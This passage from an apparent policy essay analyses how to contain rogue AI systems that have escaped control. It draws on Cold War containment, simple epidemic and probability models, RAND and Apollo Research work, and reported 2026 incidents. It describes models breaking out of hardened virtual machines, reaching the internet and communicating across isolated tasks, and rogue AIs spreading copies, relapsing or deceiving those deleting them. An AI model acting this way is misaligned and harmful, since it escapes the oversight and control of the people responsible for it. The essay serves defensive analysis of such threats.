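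### Making a deal with a rogue AI

Cold War containment always left room for negotiation, and NSC 68 argued that a diplomatic freeze defeated containment's purpose. Goldstein uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon to examine whether people could bargain with AI systems of roughly human-level power. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. The two sides may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

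An AI that is growing more powerful would make trust especially difficult. Suppose outsiders have a 90% chance of winning a war against an AI-run country, and each side would suffer losses worth 15% of everything at stake. Fighting is worth 75% to the outsiders and -5% to the AI, so both would prefer a deal that gives the AI 20%. Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 10% to 60% within a year. It could then demand at least 45%. The outsiders would do better to fight now, because 75% is more than the 55% or less they would keep later.

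In this example, peace is possible only if the AI's chance of winning rises no higher than 40%. More generally, the rise can't exceed the combined damage that war would do to both sides, here 30 percentage points. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities, though a cap would be hard to impose on an AI that had already escaped. Controlled rival AI might keep the balance steady by improving at the same rate.

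The two sides would also need limits that both could recognize, such as a border or a rule against bombing cities. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and suggests that people might give them some territory to create more common ground. This would make an AI easier to contain in Kennan's sense, because it would have something to defend. But the territory could also give the AI power stations and data centres it didn't have before, and granting it wouldn't remove any copies of the AI elsewhere.

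Ånestrand's variant of *AI 2027* ends in what he calls "a negotiated coexistence", but the agreement is between two halves of the world. Constant crises caused by rogue AIs push governments to cooperate, and the threat from Agent-4 brings the superpowers together. The world eventually settles into two politically balanced blocs, and superintelligent AI bound by a treaty oversees both.

The scenario's earlier months come closer to coexistence with rogue AI. Many of the rogue systems form mutually beneficial relationships with people. Several hundred thousand of the systems and a few million human activists support a movement for AI rights, and one person in five tells pollsters that AI systems should have legal rights. But the relationships are private arrangements. A Soviet leader could sign a treaty and order the army to obey it, but no single AI instance could commit a million others to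 an agreement, and some of those would be trying to cause destruction.

### Whether containment was stable

Over a year or two, containment looked stable because each side resisted the other's advances. When North Korea invaded the South, American and allied forces drove it back, then China drove them back, and the war ended close to the original border. Containment later failed in Cuba and South Vietnam, where Communist governments took power.

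Viewed over several decades, the Cold War standoff looks more like a transient stage. The Soviet economy fell further behind, the political system failed to adapt, and the state broke up without an invasion. The standoff had been heading towards an end for years, even though the front line in Europe barely moved.

The peaceful ending may also have involved a lot of luck. If each of the 44 years between Kennan's article and the Soviet collapse had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been about 64%. Nobody knows the real annual risk, and one Cold War is too small a sample to show whether the policy was safe.

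A standoff with an AI-run country could likewise look steady at the border while the balance of power shifted. The West could wait because the Soviet Union was weakening, even when Western governments didn't realize it. People containing an AI would need a similar reason to expect its position to get worse. The most plausible reason at present is that it might run short of chips.

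## Whether a boundary that holds today holds as AI improves

The front line in Cold War Europe survived repeated small crises, but a large enough crisis could have ended it within hours. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones. A marble in a shallow dip on a hillside rolls back after a nudge, but a hard push sends it to the foot of the hill. If rain wears down the edge of the dip, a nudge no harder than the earlier ones can send it down too.

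A boundary that keeps a loss of control local is metastable in this way if it depends on what AI systems can do. A firewall that stops this year's models may not stop next year's. Containing an escape shows that the boundary can withstand a small disturbance, but not how large a disturbance would break it or whether that threshold is falling.

### A defence that wears away

A small change to the epidemic model shows how this could happen. As before, x is the share of vulnerable machines that run a copy of the rogue AI, and b is the number of machines one copy would take over each week if the others were all free. Suppose defenders remove copies at a rate of 2(1 − x)², so that their work suffers badly as the AI takes machines from them. Then

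dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − 2x(1 − x)² = x(1 − x)[b − 2(1 − x)].

The AI's share shrinks if it is below 1 − b/2 and grows if it is above. With b at 1.5, defenders can beat any outbreak that covers less than a quarter of the machines. Now let the AI get 5% better at taking over machines each month while the defence stays the same:

| Month | b | Smallest outbreak that defeats the defence | Time for a small outbreak to halve |
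|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 25% of machines | 1.4 weeks |
| 3 | 1.74 | 13% | 2.6 weeks |
| 5 | 1.91 | 4% | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 2.01 | Any outbreak | It grows |

For five months every small outbreak dies away, so counting only successes would not show that the defence was weakening. The last column gives some warning, because a system recovers more slowly as it nears its tipping point. Ecologists look for the same slowdown as a sign that a lake or fishery may collapse. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of how long responders took to clear up each incident, but the incidents of 2026 are too few and too different to show a trend.

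### Fifty escapes

If each of 50 escapes has a 1% chance of becoming a general loss of control, there is, as before, a 39% chance that at least one does. That assumes the 50th escape is exactly as dangerous as the first. It might be less dangerous, because defenders learn, or more dangerous, because AI has improved in the meantime:

| Change after each escape | Danger of the 50th escape | Chance that at least one of 50 becomes general |
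|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39% |
| Defenders cut the danger by 10% | 0.006% | 9.5% |
| Better AI raises it by 5% | 11% | 88% |
| Both of these | 0.06% | 16% |
| Better AI raises it by 5%, defenders cut it by 3% | 2.5% | 56% |

In the first row, each escape has only a 1% chance of leading to a general loss of control, but one is still certain in the long run. In the second row, the total risk never passes 10%, even if the escapes go on forever. An imperfect boundary can therefore last indefinitely, as long as the danger keeps falling by some fixed proportion with each escape.

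However, AI improves whether or not anything escapes. Suppose better AI raises an escape's chance of causing a general loss of control by 5% a month, and defenders cut that chance by 10% after each escape. With an escape every month, the chance falls each time, and the total chance of a general loss of control never passes 17%. With an escape only once a year, each is about 60% more likely to cause a general loss of control than the last, and the total chance reaches 56% within eight years. If defenders learn only from real escapes, rare escapes are safer for the first few years but worse in the long run. This is a good argument for staging escapes so that defenders can learn from those too.

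Nobody knows whether 1% is close to the right starting point. Besides the incidents of January to July, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. That makes seven well-documented escapes in 2026, and none became general. But even if each had carried a 10% chance of becoming general, there would still have been a 48% chance that all seven stayed limited. These escapes are also weak evidence about an AI that was trying to survive.

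### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research expect the danger to last. They argue that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Their comparison is to sitting on a powder keg. The argument has four main premises:

1. AI abilities will keep growing.
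2. Economic and strategic pressure will put AI into more sensitive work, with more tools and wider permissions.
3. Nobody can guarantee that such a system will never malfunction. It might be misaligned, or it might simply have a fault, which they call a "pure malfunction".
4. Whenever a system's abilities, tools, permissions or surroundings change, people face the same risk afresh.

They conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability lead to a loss of control, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If society can't avoid that state, they want it to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans. They count anything from the Bounded grade upward as a loss of control, so a disaster that people contained at great expense would fulfil the prediction.

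The first premise is hard to dispute for the next few years. The UK AI Security Institute's July tests provide some evidence for the second. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the agents in those tests never had to break out of their test environment, because they could already do more than they were authorized to do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, but they expect commercial pressure to weaken this rule.

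Companies can resist this pressure, though. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An 11-day pause is a small sacrifice, and it doesn't show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

The premise about malfunctions is probably weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues give the example of a rare string of characters that made older GPT models explain the word "distribute" when asked what the string meant. A fault like that could cause a blackout if the model were running a power grid. But it is hard to imagine such a fault producing a long, skilful effort to avoid being switched off, since random faults usually make a system worse at what it does. Pure malfunctions therefore support a prediction of damaging accidents, while the prediction of a rogue AI depends on misalignment, which researchers might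 solve or at least make much rarer.

The arithmetic of the 50 escapes also applies to rolling the dice. It is enough for the danger to fall steadily, though Stix and colleagues write as if society would be safe only with a guarantee that the probability of a malfunction is zero. Computer crime is an encouraging precedent. Sourbut notes that it costs trillions of dollars a year but remains largely manageable, mostly because defenders find and fix weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them. That amounts to decades of perennial suspension. The precedent is imperfect, because no single computer crime has threatened everyone's ability to respond to the next one.

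Stix and colleagues raise a practical difficulty that may matter more than any of the premises. If nothing goes wrong, people may not know whether the AI is harmless or the safeguards are the only thing stopping it. The safeguards cost money every month, so someone will always argue that they are unnecessary.

### Containing an AI without removing it

The same temptation arises after an incident. As Gruetzemacher warns, relaxing containment before removing the AI "essentially resets the clock".

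Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a rogue AI, and the number falls by 30% a week while governments restrict the networks but grows by 20% a week otherwise. Restrictions would take about 26 weeks to reduce the number to a single copy. If governments lift them after 12 weeks, when about 99% of the copies are gone and the crisis seems to be over, the remaining 138 will grow back to 10,000 within another 24 weeks, so the 12 weeks of disruption will have set the AI back by less than a year.

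Gruetzemacher expects a rogue AI to come back by default when people restart the machines it was running on, even if it has made no special preparations. Data centres might therefore need a "safe mode" in which to start up and run checks before returning to normal work. A contained AI that is still running might also deceive or persuade the people trying to delete it. Replacing all the network and computing hardware would remove nearly all doubt that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely to happen unless the damage has come close to an existential catastrophe.

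A relapse could also be worse than the original incident. The AI would know how the authorities had responded the first time. If other developers had kept working during the containment, it might also find better open-weight models to download when the networks came back. Defenders would have learned from the first round too, but after months of restrictions, they might not agree to a second round.

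### The price of a last resort

Containing an AI would do far more harm if it had already spread widely. The mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response affects no more than one data centre. The harshest shuts down so much power and production that it would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

The global options that Vermeer compared for RAND, such as an internet shutdown or nuclear explosions in space, are among the more drastic responses. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better whenever responders could identify specific targets.

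An internet shutdown illustrates the problem with acting late. One approach targets the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its 13 root servers have 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. Many computers keep temporary copies of the records, so if all 13 servers went down, most lookups would probably take about a day to fail. But a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and work without the names. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables might disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private links would still work. Either way, the AI would survive, and people would have to track it down without the internet.

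Using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against the AI has a similar flaw. According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The pulse would then have crippled systems people needed to fight the AI.

A threat to use such measures is only as strong as a government's willingness to carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would do $1 trillion of damage and have an even chance of preventing a $20 trillion disaster. On average, the shutdown is worth ordering only if the disaster is more than 10% likely. If backup systems and stockpiles cut the shutdown's damage to $200 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%. Gruetzemacher argues on this basis for investing in resilience, which makes leaders more likely to act in time. Gruetzemacher also wants very firm evidence before anyone orders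 the harshest measures, but an AI that doubled its numbers every two days would grow elevenfold during a week of checking.

The preparations for a quick decision were not in place in 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also from RAND, found no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. They warned that containment could fail if an AI had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Their recommendations include regular drills, incident reporting rules, and better tracking of computing resources. RAND also ran four sessions of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, drew much the same lesson as Vermeer, that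 the United States would need to prepare beforehand because its existing capabilities would fall short once such agents had spread widely.

Last-resort measures therefore don't make a boundary much stronger. They might stop a general loss of control from becoming permanent, but only by causing a disaster themselves. The boundary has to hold earlier, while responders still know which building the AI is running in.

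### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of its own code before the later stages of their training. The measure, called pretraining loss, falls as prediction improves. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

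The forum user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the graph would show OpenAI catching up and would soon end. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation.

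A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on an index that combines many benchmark results. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two changes don't add up to a fourfold acceleration. Anthropic may just have benefited from a training method that OpenAI had used first.

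Other evidence suggests a faster pace. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that, if a recent METR assessment of Anthropic is right, AI is already speeding up AI research much more than Davidson had expected, and the speedup is also growing faster than expected. Davidson considers this strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

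Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to whether an AI could escape, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). There is more direct evidence of hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI had discovered the break-in at Hugging Face about a month earlier, and the September incident followed about a month later.

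Even if the sceptics are right about the trend, the boundary may be no safer. A lasting acceleration in AI ability would weaken it faster. A one-off jump would also put it under sudden strain, but defenders would then have time to recover.

### Whether the defences are keeping up

OpenAI's defences are stronger than they were in July. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

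OpenAI also tests its new barriers by having its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences. It is reassuring that the company found these weaknesses before an unsupervised model did, but worrying that they existed in a system it had designed after the July incident. The tests also can't show what a stronger model would find.

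A single improvement to a boundary helps only temporarily if AI keeps getting better at escaping. If new barriers make escape eight times harder and AI's ability to get past them doubles every six months, escape will be as easy as before after 18 months, or after nine months if ability doubles every three. To hold the boundary, developers would have to keep making improvements of that size, and OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence for each one is hard to carry over to the next model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it may struggle to make its safety arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

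Some barriers depend less on how capable the AI is. Gruetzemacher recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around, rather than on people outsmarting it. For example, if a network cable is unplugged, even a very capable AI would have to turn to methods that could well fail or be discovered, such as persuading someone to plug it back in. Some risk remains, but how it grows then depends on AI getting better at persuading people as well as at finding software flaws. These barriers are also hard to use widely, because most AI systems are useful only when connected to something.

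Detection has probably improved least. In 2025, one institute's exercises had already found monitoring and response lagging. In December 2026, the same institute published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), which argues that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's abilities. The July timeline supports this criticism, because a 35-second off switch would barely have shortened OpenAI's 11-day delay. The automatic stop should help more, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem. But it works only if the monitoring detects what the model is doing, and it covers only OpenAI's own machines.

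The most direct way to stop AI from advancing faster than its defences would be to delay more capable models until the defences are ready. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In the model at the start of this section, b would then stop rising until the removal rate had caught up. Kaplan favours such shared measures but warns that basing limits on loss alone has drawbacks.

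These limits would bind only the companies that adopted them. A developer that refused could keep training, and someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep improving it. An escaped AI wouldn't observe the limits either, but it would have trouble training a successor, so a pause would probably help the defenders more than it helped the AI.
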